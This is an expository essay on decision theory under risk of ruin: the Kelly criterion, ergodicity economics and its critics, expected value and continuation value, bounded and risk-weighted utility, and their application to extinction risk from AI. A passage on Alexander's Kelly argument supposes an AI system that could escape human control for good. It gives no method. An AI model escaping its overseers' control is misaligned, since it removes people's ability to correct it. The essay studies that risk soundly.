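Kelly claimed less for his rule than some of his followers did. He wrote that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. He also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting his winnings. This gambler should maximize his expected value, because his gains add up instead of multiplying and a loss cannot reduce his later stakes. Kelly's argument for maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth therefore applies only where wealth compounds over many bets, and even there a person may reasonably want something other than the fastest growth.

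### Gambling the Earth at 51 to 49

A person whose utility rises in direct proportion to wealth is risk-neutral, and should stake everything on every favorable bet. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended this view about the welfare of the whole world in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it again and again, double or nothing.

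Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the two Earths were in universes that do not interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway and the copy would not double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know that the game worked as described, but agreed to set this aside. Cowen then asked what chance there was that anything would be left, and whether he had "St. Petersburg paradoxed" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. "Not necessarily," Bankman-Fried answered. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

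Both men were describing the same probabilities. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent, so the average after ten rounds is 1.22 Earths. The chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 840, and the survivors would have 1,024 Earths. A risk-neutral player has no best plan for this game, because one more round always raises the average but playing for ever is certain to leave nothing.

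*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends taking such a bet and argues that there is no real paradox for anyone who fully accepts the premise. That is right when the prize is stated in utility, because utility already accounts for how much the player dislikes risk. Cowen's prize was a second Earth, however, and a player who thinks two Earths are less than twice as good as one can refuse the bet. If two are worth 1.9 times as much as one, a 51 percent chance of winning makes the bet worth 0.51 × 1.9, or 0.97 of an Earth, and the player should decline. A 53 percent chance would make it worth about 1.01 Earths, and the player should accept.

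Refusing the bet at 51 to 49 therefore takes only a small departure from risk neutrality. Logarithmic utility over the number of Earths departs much further, since it would also rule out a bet with a 99.9999 percent chance of success. It doesn't resolve the St. Petersburg paradox either, because every utility function without an upper limit has its own version of the paradox, with payouts that grow faster than in the original. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who learned of Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960 and used the rule in casino blackjack, makes this point in a survey of the Kelly criterion (Thorp 2006).

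FTX collapsed later in 2022. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the judge called him a man willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) places this remark next to the passage from the interview. His conviction for misusing customers' money does not settle whether his reasoning about the Earth was sound.

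### Staking civilization on a technology

In 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly's rule to civilization in a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had warned that opponents of AI might repeat the mistakes of the campaign against nuclear power. Alexander agreed that technology is a very good bet overall. Leaded gasoline, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were losing bets, but society mostly recovered and went on to make others. He argued that a technology that could destroy the world is different because pursuing it stakes everything at once. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and abundance. If they try ten like AI at the same odds, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise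 everyone dies.

The comparison works well for technologies with limited losses, and Kelly's gambler, who bets a dollar each week, fits them even better. Such technologies amount to many bets, none of which can cause ruin, so going by expected value is safe.

Kelly wrote that his theory applies outside gambling only if the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary the amount he stakes. Several of Alexander's readers argued that AI meets the second condition because the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate bets. They thought Kelly's advice would be to do some research, see how it goes, and then do more. This is a good argument about systems that people can contain or shut down, like those behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

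The stake in Kelly's sense, though, is whatever a failure would destroy, however little the project costs. If a system could escape human control for good, building it more cheaply does not reduce the stake. Working in stages does not make that last bet smaller, but it can improve the odds if the lessons from weaker systems carry over to one that nobody can correct.

Other readers objected to the even odds, which are the main reason the figure is as low as 1 in 1,024. If each of the ten bets had a 90 percent chance of going well, humanity would survive all ten 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it would survive 90 percent of the time. One reader added that the opponents of nuclear power probably thought their odds were just as bad. The figure also assumes that the bets are independent. If all ten depended on one unknown fact, the chance of surviving them would be one half. Alexander's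 objection would still stand, because it applies in full to the first bet.

Under Kelly's formula, even nearly infinite benefits do not change the answer, because the stake can never exceed the chance of winning. But this limit comes from the logarithm, and Samuelson's objection applies here too, since a reader who values the future differently has no reason to accept the limit.

The analogy is weakest in its treatment of the money the gambler does not stake, which Kelly's formula assumes is safe. Alexander's readers pointed out that a gambler can walk out of a casino, but if a country gives up AI, somebody else may build it, and a civilization without AI still faces other dangers. Applied literally, the logarithm also cannot compare the options, because each carries some chance of extinction and so has an expected logarithm of minus infinity.

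Alexander did not apply it literally. He thought the first vaccination was worth doing even though it had some tiny chance of killing everybody, and he found it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later. If such exceptions are allowed, the decision about AI depends on how likely ruin is, how much good the technology would do, and how dangerous waiting is.

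## Averages over people and averages over time: ergodicity economics

Samuelson and the defenders of the Kelly rule agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about what a gambler should want. The physicist Ole Peters thinks the mathematics largely settles that question too. Since about 2011 he and his colleagues have been developing ergodicity economics, a research programme based on the claim that a person should judge a gamble by what happens to his own wealth over time. They argue that economists have instead judged gambles by averaging over imagined copies of the gambler, whose winnings he will never receive.

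### Peters's coin

The programme's standard example is a repeated coin toss. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5, tails multiplies it by 0.6, and he stakes all his money every round. If he starts with $100, he has $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105, so the mean grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90, a loss of 10 percent in two rounds or about 5 percent a round. Heads and tails come up about equally often over a long run, so the typical player loses money at about this rate.

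| Rounds | Mean wealth (start = 1) | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10^21 | about 10^−23 | 0.01% |

After 100 rounds the mean is about 130 times the starting stake, while the median player has half a percent of his stake left. A player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and only 14 percent of players get that many. A few very large fortunes raise the mean. A player who throws 71 heads multiplies his money by more than a million. Only about one player in 62,000 throws 71 or more, but on average these players hold more than half of all the money.

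The mean and the typical result differ because the gains compound. Suppose instead that heads always adds $50 and tails always takes away $40, however much the player has, and that he can go into debt. If he starts with $100, the first toss is the same gamble as in the compounding game, but after 100 rounds the mean and the median are both $600, and 86 percent of players are ahead.

### Ergodic quantities

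An ensemble average is an average over many parallel players at one moment. A time average is what one player experiences over a long run of play. A quantity is ergodic if the two are the same. Peters and Gell-Mann define this more exactly with two conditions in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. The expected value must stay constant over time, and the average along a single run must converge to it with probability one. Rolls of a die meet both conditions. Physicists developed the idea in the 19th century for systems such as gases, where the average speed of all the molecules at one instant can be used in place of the average speed of one molecule over a long time.

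Wealth is not ergodic in either coin game, because its expected value keeps changing. With fixed stakes, the change in wealth per round is ergodic. Its expected value is always $5, and a single player's average gain per round also approaches $5. When the stakes compound, the change in dollars depends on how much the player already has, so it is not ergodic. The change in the logarithm of the player's wealth is ergodic, because heads always adds 0.405 and tails always subtracts 0.511. The average change is −0.053, and e^−0.053 is about 0.95, so the typical player loses about 5 percent a round.

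### From the dynamics to the quantity to maximise

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) gives the general method. It starts from the wealth dynamics, the rule by which wealth changes over time, and assumes that people prefer the option whose probability of leaving them richer than the alternatives approaches one as time passes. To find that option, the method uses a function of wealth, called the ergodicity transformation, whose changes have the same probability distribution at every level of wealth. The function's expected change in one round equals its average change per round over a long time, so the player can compare options with a one-round calculation.

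The size of the fluctuations determines the function. If wealth x fluctuates by an amount b(x), a function v(x) fluctuates by about b(x) times its slope. For v to fluctuate equally at every level of wealth, its slope must be proportional to 1/b(x). When gains add, the fluctuations in wealth are constant, so v is a straight line. When gains multiply, the fluctuations are proportional to wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/x and v is the logarithm. If the fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth, v is the square root, which Cramer proposed to Bernoulli. Such a function exists only if the average drift of wealth equals b(x) × (α/β + b′(x)/2), where α is the rate at which v drifts, β is the size of its fluctuations, and b′ is the slope of b.

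Expected utility theory selects the option with the highest expected utility, and the method above selects the one with the highest expected change in v. The two agree whenever a person's utility function is the ergodicity transformation, apart from a change of scale or starting point. On this view, Bernoulli's logarithm is the right function for anybody whose wealth compounds, regardless of how much they enjoy money, and a person who looks timid or reckless may only be responding to their circumstances.

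Peters and Adamou also prove a converse, that any utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse is the growth-maximising one under some wealth dynamics. Even a risk-seeking function can qualify, if fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. A poor person then does well to gamble, because once he is rich he will tend to stay rich. Since some dynamics will fit almost any taste for risk, the theory is harder to test from choices alone, and a fair test has to control the dynamics.

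The theory also gives a reason to cooperate. If two players of Peters's coin toss separately and split their combined money equally after every round, their long-run loss shrinks from 5 percent a round to 0.2 percent. Three players who do this gain 1.6 percent a round. A lone player can gain 0.6 percent a round by betting only a quarter of his wealth, the Kelly fraction, each time. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, apply the same reasoning to insurance. If somebody faces an even chance of gaining 140 percent of his wealth or losing 60 percent, by their formulas he should pay up to 2.0 percent of his wealth to avoid the gamble, and an equally rich neighbour should take it on for 1.4 percent, so both gain from a contract. They present this as an alternative to the usual explanation that people dislike risk, but a person with logarithmic utility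 would agree to the same terms.

### The Copenhagen experiment

The two theories make different predictions about someone who moves between additive and multiplicative dynamics. If his attitude to risk is a fixed trait, it should stay the same. If he is trying to grow his wealth, he should be indifferent to risk when gains add and act as though he had logarithmic utility when they multiply.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 18 people, who gambled inside a brain scanner on two days. Each day they received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched nine abstract images change this sum, so that they could learn the effect of each image. On the additive day, each image added or removed a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their money by a fixed factor, from about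 one half to about two. They then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each consisting of two images with an even chance of either, without seeing the results. At the end of each day, the researchers randomly picked ten of the gambles each participant had chosen, applied them to the participant's money and paid out the total.

The researchers summarised each person's choices with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average rise was 1.00, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant was closer to Peters's prediction than to an unchanging attitude to risk. On each day, 25 of the choices were between gambles that linear and logarithmic utility rank differently. Participants chose the option that logarithmic utility favours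 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they chose it 49 percent of the time, though the theory predicts that they would mostly avoid it.

The decision theorists Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised the experiment's design in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They pointed out that compounding is harder to work out than addition and that people are more cautious when they are unsure of the odds, so confusion alone could have made participants avoid risk on the multiplicative day. The experimenters had also limited the total payout, so neither set of gambles was purely additive or purely multiplicative. Finally, the analysis treated the result of every choice as money in hand, but expected utility theory should apply to the final total, which was all the participants received.

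Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found in a later experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, that people were more cautious under multiplicative dynamics, but only when they had to decide quickly. The stronger test is Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, a replication with a preregistered design and analysis. Its 58 participants could always see their wealth on the screen, updated after each of 160 choices per session. All 58 had a higher risk-aversion parameter in the multiplicative session, and the estimates again lay closer to 0 and 1 than to a constant value.

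This makes confusion about current wealth a much less likely explanation. It does not fully answer the point about final payouts, because Skjold and colleagues still analysed each choice separately. A person with a fixed, cautious attitude to his final payout might reasonably take more risk when gains add, since he can expect later gains of the same size whether or not he wins the current bet. When gains multiply, losing the current bet also shrinks all his later gains. He would then appear to switch utility functions. In the replication, people who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44), so personality still seems to matter. Peters co-wrote the replication, and one by sceptics would carry more weight.

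### The dispute with economists

Peters brought ergodicity economics to a wide audience in 2019 with *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in Nature Physics, in which he accused expected utility theory of making "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity." Doctor and colleagues replied that the theory makes no such assumption. It applies even to a choice that a person makes only once, and the person never has to receive the average. Its classic justifications rest on conditions for consistent preferences, not on averages over time or over people. On their account, Peters's own theory needs ergodicity.

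This describes the theory correctly. Peters and Gell-Mann answered that a gamble outside time is an ill-conceived idea, because every gamble affects what a person can do next: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." They conceded that they had not developed their methods for a bet after which the player dies. Peters and Adamou now sum up the complaint as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility." This slogan fits a risk-neutral player of the coin gamble, who almost always ends up with almost nothing. But such a player, like Samuelson's Tom, accepts this for the sake of the rare enormous win. Peters thinks this preference unreasonable, but no calculation about time averages can show that it is inconsistent.

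Samuelson had also objected that time averages assume an endless future. Peters (2011) replied that ensemble averages assume something worse, an endless supply of parallel universes. A person's time is limited but can be long, whereas he has only one world. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an expected value as a forecast, but it is less effective against those who use it only to weigh possibilities, as Doctor and colleagues do.

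Their best example against the growth rate concerns a person with $10,000 and three rounds to play. Process A multiplies his wealth by one thousandth in every round, so he is certain to finish with a thousandth of a cent. In each round of process B, he has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of multiplying his wealth by ten and a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000, which is as good as losing everything. His chance of finishing with $10 million is better than 99.9 percent. Measured in powers of ten, the growth rate is −3 a round for A and about −19 for B, so the growth-rate rule ranks A above B, though almost nobody would choose A.

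Peters's rule is right about the very long run. After about 7,000 rounds, the near-total loss has more likely than not happened at least once, leaving a player of B worse off than a player of A. But someone who plays only three rounds will never reach the long run that the growth rate describes. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes as Peters's rule does.

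Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the programme has produced hardly any predictions that could turn out to be false. Toda, an economist, begins with an investor who divides his money between a safe asset that returns r a year and stocks that return μ on average with volatility σ. If he keeps a share θ in stocks, his long-run growth rate is

r + (μ − r)θ − σ²θ²/2,

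where the last term is the growth that he loses to fluctuations. The growth rate is highest when θ = (μ − r)/σ². Standard theory gives the same answer divided by the investor's own risk aversion γ, so the two agree only when γ is 1. If stocks return 8 percent with 20 percent volatility and the safe asset returns 3 percent, ergodicity economics tells everybody to borrow and put 125 percent of their wealth in stocks. An investor with a γ of 3 would want 42 percent.

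Toda accepts that this prediction is testable, which weakens the charge in his title, and Peters and Adamou point to the experiments as tests of another. His second problem is harder for ergodicity economics to answer. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income in each, and must decide how much to spend and how much to invest. Any doctoral student in economics could set up and solve this problem, but maximising growth gives no reason ever to spend anything. The 2026 paper provides the treatment Peters and Gell-Mann had promised of dynamics that are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative, but it covers only wealth, not spending.

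Critics also argue that the theory cannot compare bets with different dynamics, because it measures additive bets in dollars per round and multiplicative bets in percent per round. People do choose between such options, for example between a salary and a share in a business, although Peters and Gell-Mann wrote that people can choose their gambles but "do not get to choose the mode of repetition." Peters and Adamou's basic criterion, being richer in the end, does rank these options, but not helpfully. It prefers one dollar growing at 0.1 percent a week to an income of $1,000 a week, because compound growth always overtakes steady growth eventually, in this case after about 320 years.

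### Non-ergodicity without ruin

Peters's coin never ruins a player in the strict sense, because multiplying his wealth by 0.6 cannot reduce it to zero. A player who is down to about half a percent of his stake would recover with thirteen heads in a row. He reaches an absorbing state only because money comes in cents, and a typical player who starts with $100 has less than one cent after about 175 rounds.

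Ruin can also happen without compounding. If a gambler wins 51 percent of his one-unit bets, his average gain per bet over time is the same as the average over many gamblers, as long as he is still playing. Yet he will probably go bust if he starts with only ten units. Players of Peters's coin can protect themselves by staking less or, because they toss separately, by sharing their winnings. Sharing does not help against an event that destroys everybody at once.

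Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also use non-ergodicity, but for a purpose unrelated to ruin: to argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* introduces the idea with Peters's coin and then applies it to machine learning. A system's results on past data reliably predict its future results only if both kinds of data come from the same source. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can represent them adequately.

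The coin example does little to support this. The bettor's wealth is non-ergodic, but anyone can calculate its exact distribution after any number of tosses. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. Their argument needs a different premise, that the world keeps changing in ways its past does not reveal. Even this premise would show only that success on new problems is not guaranteed.

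### The minus-infinity problem

The growth rate fails when a bet can lead to ruin in the strict sense. Consider a bet that doubles a player's wealth with probability 1 − p and leaves him with nothing with probability p. The expected change in the logarithm of his wealth is

(1 − p) × ln 2 + p × ln 0.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the probability p of losing everything is above zero, the score is minus infinity, whether p is 1 percent or 99 percent.

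This is reasonable for an endless series of such bets, since either risk makes eventual ruin certain, but the rule ignores how long the player is likely to last. The rule is not useful for a bet that happens only once.

Under Bernoulli's original formula, a player should never spend his whole fortune on a lottery ticket, even one that is certain to pay back more than it cost, because the formula counts the moment after the purchase, when he owns nothing. Peters removed this artificial version of the problem by subtracting the price from the prize before taking the logarithm. With this change, buying such a ticket no longer scores minus infinity, but a gamble that could really leave the player with nothing still does.

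Such bets can be compared by treating ruin as a very large loss instead of an infinite one. Suppose the player has $10,000 and counts ruin as if it left him with $1. The bet then scores 0.59 with a 1 percent risk of ruin and −9.1 with a 99 percent risk, and he should accept it if the risk is below about 7 percent. If he counts ruin as one cent, the limit falls to 4.8 percent, and it approaches zero as the amount shrinks. The risks he accepts therefore depend on the amount he picks, which the dynamics of his wealth do not determine. A bankrupt person could base it on what he expects to earn afterwards. Extinction leaves nobody to earn anything, so the amount has to come from a judgment about how much would be lost.

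## Whether expected value already accounts for ruin

People usually measure how bad ruin would be by adding up the value of everything that could still happen if they avoided it. This sum is called the continuation value. Some critics argue that expected value cannot account for ruin at all. Its defenders reply that it already does, as long as the sum covers the whole future. A short calculation settles much of this dispute.

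### The cost of one more risk

Let u be the value of one good year and p the hazard per year, the same in every year. Ruin is an absorbing state, so every year after it is worth zero. Somebody who is alive at the start of a year gets u this year and has a 1 − p chance of being alive at the start of the next. Because the hazard never changes, his prospects will look the same next year as they do now, so being alive has the same value V in both years:

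V = u + (1 − p)V.

Subtracting (1 − p)V from both sides leaves pV = u, so

V = u/p.

If u is 1 and p is 0.1 percent, V is 1,000, which is also the average number of good years he has left. If he takes an additional 1 percent risk of ruin this year only, his chance of ruin for the year rises to 1.1 percent and his expected value falls to 1 + 0.989 × 1,000, or 990. He loses ten good years on average. In general, taking an extra chance d of ruin once lowers his expected value by d times V. If he takes the additional risk every year, V falls by more than nine-tenths, to 1/0.011, or about 91.

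The risk could still be worth taking once if the benefit exceeded ten good years. If he takes it every year and gets a benefit b each time, his prospects are worth (1 + b)/0.011, which exceeds 1,000 only if b is more than 10. The threshold is the same, so expected value gives consistent advice about single and repeated risks. People go wrong when they leave V out. Suppose b is half a good year. Somebody who looks only at the current year sees a gain of 0.5 against a 1 percent chance of losing something worth 1, and accepts every time, which reduces the value of his prospects from 1,000 to 136.

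This calculation is an ensemble average over possible histories, and it counts heavily against the repeated risk because most of those histories end early. It doesn't use ergodicity, logarithms or time averages.

V stays finite even if later years are worth more than earlier ones, as long as their value doesn't grow too fast. For example, if people spread through space at close to the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, but under a constant hazard their chance of survival shrinks exponentially, which outweighs that growth. V becomes infinite if the value of a year grows exponentially at a rate above the hazard. Suppose that taking the 1 percent risk each year also raises the value of all later years by 2 percent. Each year then adds 0.989 × 1.02, or about 1.009, times as much to the expected total as the year before. The total is infinite, so maximizing expected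 value means taking the risk every year, although the chance of lasting 500 years is only 0.4 percent.

### A dispute about ruin games

A 2024 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, began with a post claiming that expected value misrepresents ruin games and hides the effect of repetition. The post's main example was a question Cowen had put to the philosopher William MacAskill. A button has a 90 percent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 percent chance of ending the world, and somebody presses it 200 times. In a simulation of 500 worlds, the last one ended after 59 presses. The post recommended expected value for one-off or additive gambles and ergodicity economics for repeated gambles that multiply what is at stake.

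Expected value does account for the repetition, however. The chance of surviving all 200 presses is about 1 in 1.4 billion, and the survivors would have 2^200 times today's happiness, so the expected happiness is about 10^51 times today's. Someone who is risk-neutral about happiness can know that the plan almost certainly ends the world and still approve of it. Most people would reject that conclusion, but it follows from valuing happiness linearly, not from miscounting the presses.

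One reply made this point, arguing that the post had given a reason only against linear values. Its example was square-root utility, under which a button with 51 to 49 odds scores 0.51 × 1.41, or 0.72, against 1 for leaving the world alone. The reply is right about those odds, but at the 90 percent odds in Cowen's version the button scores 1.27. Because each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, the square-root player also keeps pressing until the world ends. The reply suggested that a risk-averse player would stop after a few wins because he would have more to lose, but that holds only for utility functions that flatten out faster than the square root.

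Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, objected that any finite series of gambles can be rewritten as a single gamble. Two tosses of Peters's coin turn $100 into $36, $90 or $225, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 percent. Under the post's rule, a person offered this as one bet should accept because its expected value is $110.25, but a person offered the two tosses one after the other should refuse because the growth rate is negative, even though the final outcomes and their probabilities are identical. A defender of the rule could answer that every bet is part of a longer life of betting, but then the half of the rule that covers one-off bets would never apply.

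Ford also pointed out that the post never clearly defined ruin. He imagined a gambler with an edge who plans to win money for charity but has brought a limited amount of cash. If he loses it early he cannot continue, so his night seems to count as a ruin problem, but it would be an ordinary problem if the casino accepted his credit card. Ford thought it implausible that the two cases need different theories. The calculation above handles both, because a gambler who goes bust loses the winnings he could still have expected that night.

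He also objected that treating ruin as a special case implies that people should either drop everything to prevent an asteroid strike or admit that they cannot make decisions in a world where one might happen. With V at 1,000, a strike with a yearly chance of one in a million lowers expected value by a thousandth of a good year each year. That is a reason to spend something on prevention, but not everything.

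Finally, Ford asked what justifies using ergodicity economics to guide ethical choices. The well-known justification for expected utility theory is that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, will choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These conditions don't restrict the shape of that function, so they leave open how much a person should dislike risk.

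Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that rules for maximising growth always conflict with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Peters and his colleagues replied in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) that this critique misunderstands their theory, and that the theory has made different and sometimes better predictions than expected utility. Ford said on the forum that the reply did not really address any of the substantive points. The predictions are about how people bet, so even a perfect record would not show how people ought to weigh a chance of losing everything. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) suggests a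 more modest use for ergodicity, as a way to work out how sharply a person's utility function should curve.

### Ways to refuse all-or-nothing gambles

Anyone who wants to stop pressing Cowen's button at some point can adopt a bounded utility function, which has an upper limit that no amount of happiness can reach. Suppose a player scores n worlds' worth of happiness as n/(n + 1), so that one world scores 1/2, two score 2/3 and a thousand score 0.999. He presses the 90 percent button twice, is indifferent about a third press, and refuses after that. If he is repeatedly offered a 99 percent chance of a thousand times as much happiness and a 1 percent chance of none, he accepts exactly once. This is close to what many people say they would do. The square-root player would keep accepting forever, and the logarithmic player would never accept.

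A bounded function also has odd consequences. Once the player has a thousand worlds, he turns down any risk of ruin above 0.1 percent, however large the prize. His choices can also depend on people he cannot affect, though it is hard to see why they should. Suppose he can save one world for certain or take a 60 percent chance of saving two. If no other worlds exist, he saves one, because the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. If he then learns of a thousand happy worlds in a distant galaxy, his utility becomes almost linear over small changes, and he should take the gamble instead.

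The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps the values of the outcomes as they are and changes the weight of the probabilities. It starts from the worst outcome, with utility u_0, and adds each improvement on it in turn:

u_0 + (u_1 − u_0) × r(P_1) + (u_2 − u_1) × r(P_2) + …

P_1 is the chance of getting at least u_1, P_2 the chance of getting at least u_2, and so on. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(P) is P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(P) is P², a 51 percent chance counts as 26 percent, so a 51-to-49 chance of doubling the world scores 0.52 and the player refuses it. A 90 percent chance counts as 81 percent, so Cowen's button scores 1.62 and the player presses it forever, as the square-root player does.

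A player could choose an r that ignores small chances, such as one that counts any chance below 1 in 1,000 as zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If he has to fix the number of presses in advance, he chooses 65, which gives him a 1 in 940 chance of surviving. But if he can decide again after surviving the 65th press, the next one has a 90 percent chance of success, so he presses again, and he does the same after every later success. By his original standards, pressing forever is worth nothing, so he does better to commit to 65 presses and avoid learning the results along the way.

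*Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]* (2020) includes a similar objection, that theories which depart from expected utility can make people avoid information that would lead them to choose an option they currently dislike because its odds are unclear. This is a serious drawback in a theory meant to guide decisions about extinction, where people badly need to keep learning.

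### Futures with no expected value

The formula V = u/p assumes that the hazard never gets close to zero. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) considers what happens if it can. If humanity settles many places across the universe, the expansion of space will eventually pull them so far apart that events in one cannot affect another. The settlements would then serve as backups for each other, like Eubanks's hard drives, because extinction would require a separate disaster in each.

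Wilkinson models these settlements as a population in which each one may die out or found another. If a settlement is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, their combined lifespan has no finite average. Wilkinson also allows for futures in which most lives are miserable, so the total value could be enormously positive or enormously negative. The expected value is then the sum of an infinite positive amount and an infinite negative one, which is undefined.

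Even a small probability that this model is right makes the expected value of the whole future undefined, so expected value cannot rank any two options, even in a trivial choice. Wilkinson argues that this problem remains even if growth probably cannot continue for ever, or some physical event could probably destroy every settlement at once, because nobody knows this for certain and any remaining chance that the model is right is enough to cause the problem. The argument therefore depends on whether a person may give such a speculative model a probability of exactly zero.

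One way to get a finite average is to adopt an attitude to risk on which utility flattens out for both very good and very bad futures, so that extreme outcomes matter less. In this model the square root flattens out too slowly, but the cube root works, as does any function with limits at both ends. Wilkinson considers this a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk but does not endorse it. Buchak's defence of risk aversion appeals to a person's own preferences, whereas here the theory would impose an attitude to risk from outside. Wilkinson also raises the worry that it is a mistake to choose an attitude to risk because it makes a hard case manageable, when simple cases would be a better guide.

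Wilkinson instead extends expected value with a method called Invariant Value Theory. It removes an equal share of probability from the best and the worst outcomes and averages what remains. The option's value is the number this average approaches as the removed share shrinks to zero. If good and bad futures are exactly balanced, the value is zero. A version that compares two options directly can rank the options in every case Wilkinson considers, but it sometimes violates Independence, one of the conditions behind expected utility theory. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, A is still at least as good when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.

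The theory implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in humanity's chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. This puts a risk-neutral theory close to ruin-based precaution, the rule that no benefit justifies a real chance of irreversible ruin. But if the future is more likely to be bad, the theory implies that extinction is better. And because it compares one future with another, it can still justify a 10 percent risk of losing the future in exchange for a 90 percent chance of doubling its value. Wilkinson cautions that this method, too, might fail under more complicated models of the future.

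### Different claims about AI

People who use ruin to argue against building advanced AI sometimes mean only that developers are calculating badly. A company might treat each release as a one-off, or consider only its own losses, in which case human extinction would count as no worse than bankruptcy. Both are already mistakes by the standard of expected value. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI was above 10 percent, and if V is 1,000, a 10 percent risk means an expected loss of at least 100 good years.

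A correct calculation can still favour the risk. If values are linear, a 10 percent chance of extinction is worth accepting for anything that would make the rest of the future more than 11 percent better. Someone who accepts the estimates but rejects this conclusion has a different attitude to risk. The table shows how much better the future must be to justify a single all-or-nothing gamble. The bounded function is n/(n + 1), where n is the value of the future and today's expected future is 1.

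| Attitude | 1% risk of ruin | 10% risk | 49% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 1.01 times as good | 1.11 times | 1.96 times |
| Square-root utility, or linear value with r(P) = P² | 1.02 times | 1.23 times | 3.84 times |
| Bounded utility | 1.02 times | 1.25 times | 50 times |
| Refusal of any chance of ruin | never | never | never |

The first three attitudes hardly differ at a 1 percent risk, and at 10 percent they probably differ less than people's guesses about the benefits of AI do. Attitudes to risk matter much more when ruin is about as likely as success. A risk-tolerant developer also needs a reason to apply his own attitude to everybody else, since everyone would share the outcome. This is a version of Wilkinson's worry about imposing an attitude from outside.

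The last row is a new decision rule. Expected utility theory assumes that if A is better than B, and B is better than ruin, then some gamble between A and ruin is also better than B, provided that the chance of ruin is small enough. Anyone who refuses every such gamble rejects this assumption. Most people act on it, for example when they accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash to drive to a better restaurant. A defender of the rule has to explain why extinction is different, perhaps because it is shared and leaves nobody to recover. Ergodicity economics is of little help with a single launch, because its argument against a gamble depends on repetition.

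You can tell which of these claims a person is making by asking what benefit would change their mind. Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with a nearly full revolver makes sense without any new rule. If five of the six chambers are loaded, even someone with linear values should refuse unless success would make the future more than six times as good, and someone with the bounded function should refuse however large the prize. Yampolskiy's demand that a superintelligence never make a mistake also makes sense without a new rule if the alternative is an extra 1 percent hazard every year, which cuts V from 1,000 to about 91.

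## How a continuing risk changes the value of preventing one catastrophe

The expected loss from a risk of ruin is the probability of ruin times the continuation value, which is the value of the future that ruin would prevent. Anyone who expects an enormous future therefore has a strong reason to prevent ruin now. But the size of the expected future depends on later risks. If ruin is likely in every century, preventing it in this century mostly postpones it.

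The philosopher David Thorstad uses this fact in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to challenge people who believe both that humanity faces a high risk of destruction this century (the philosopher Toby Ord estimates one in six) and that lowering this risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

### A constant risk

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so the value V of the future is

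V = (1 − r)(v + V).

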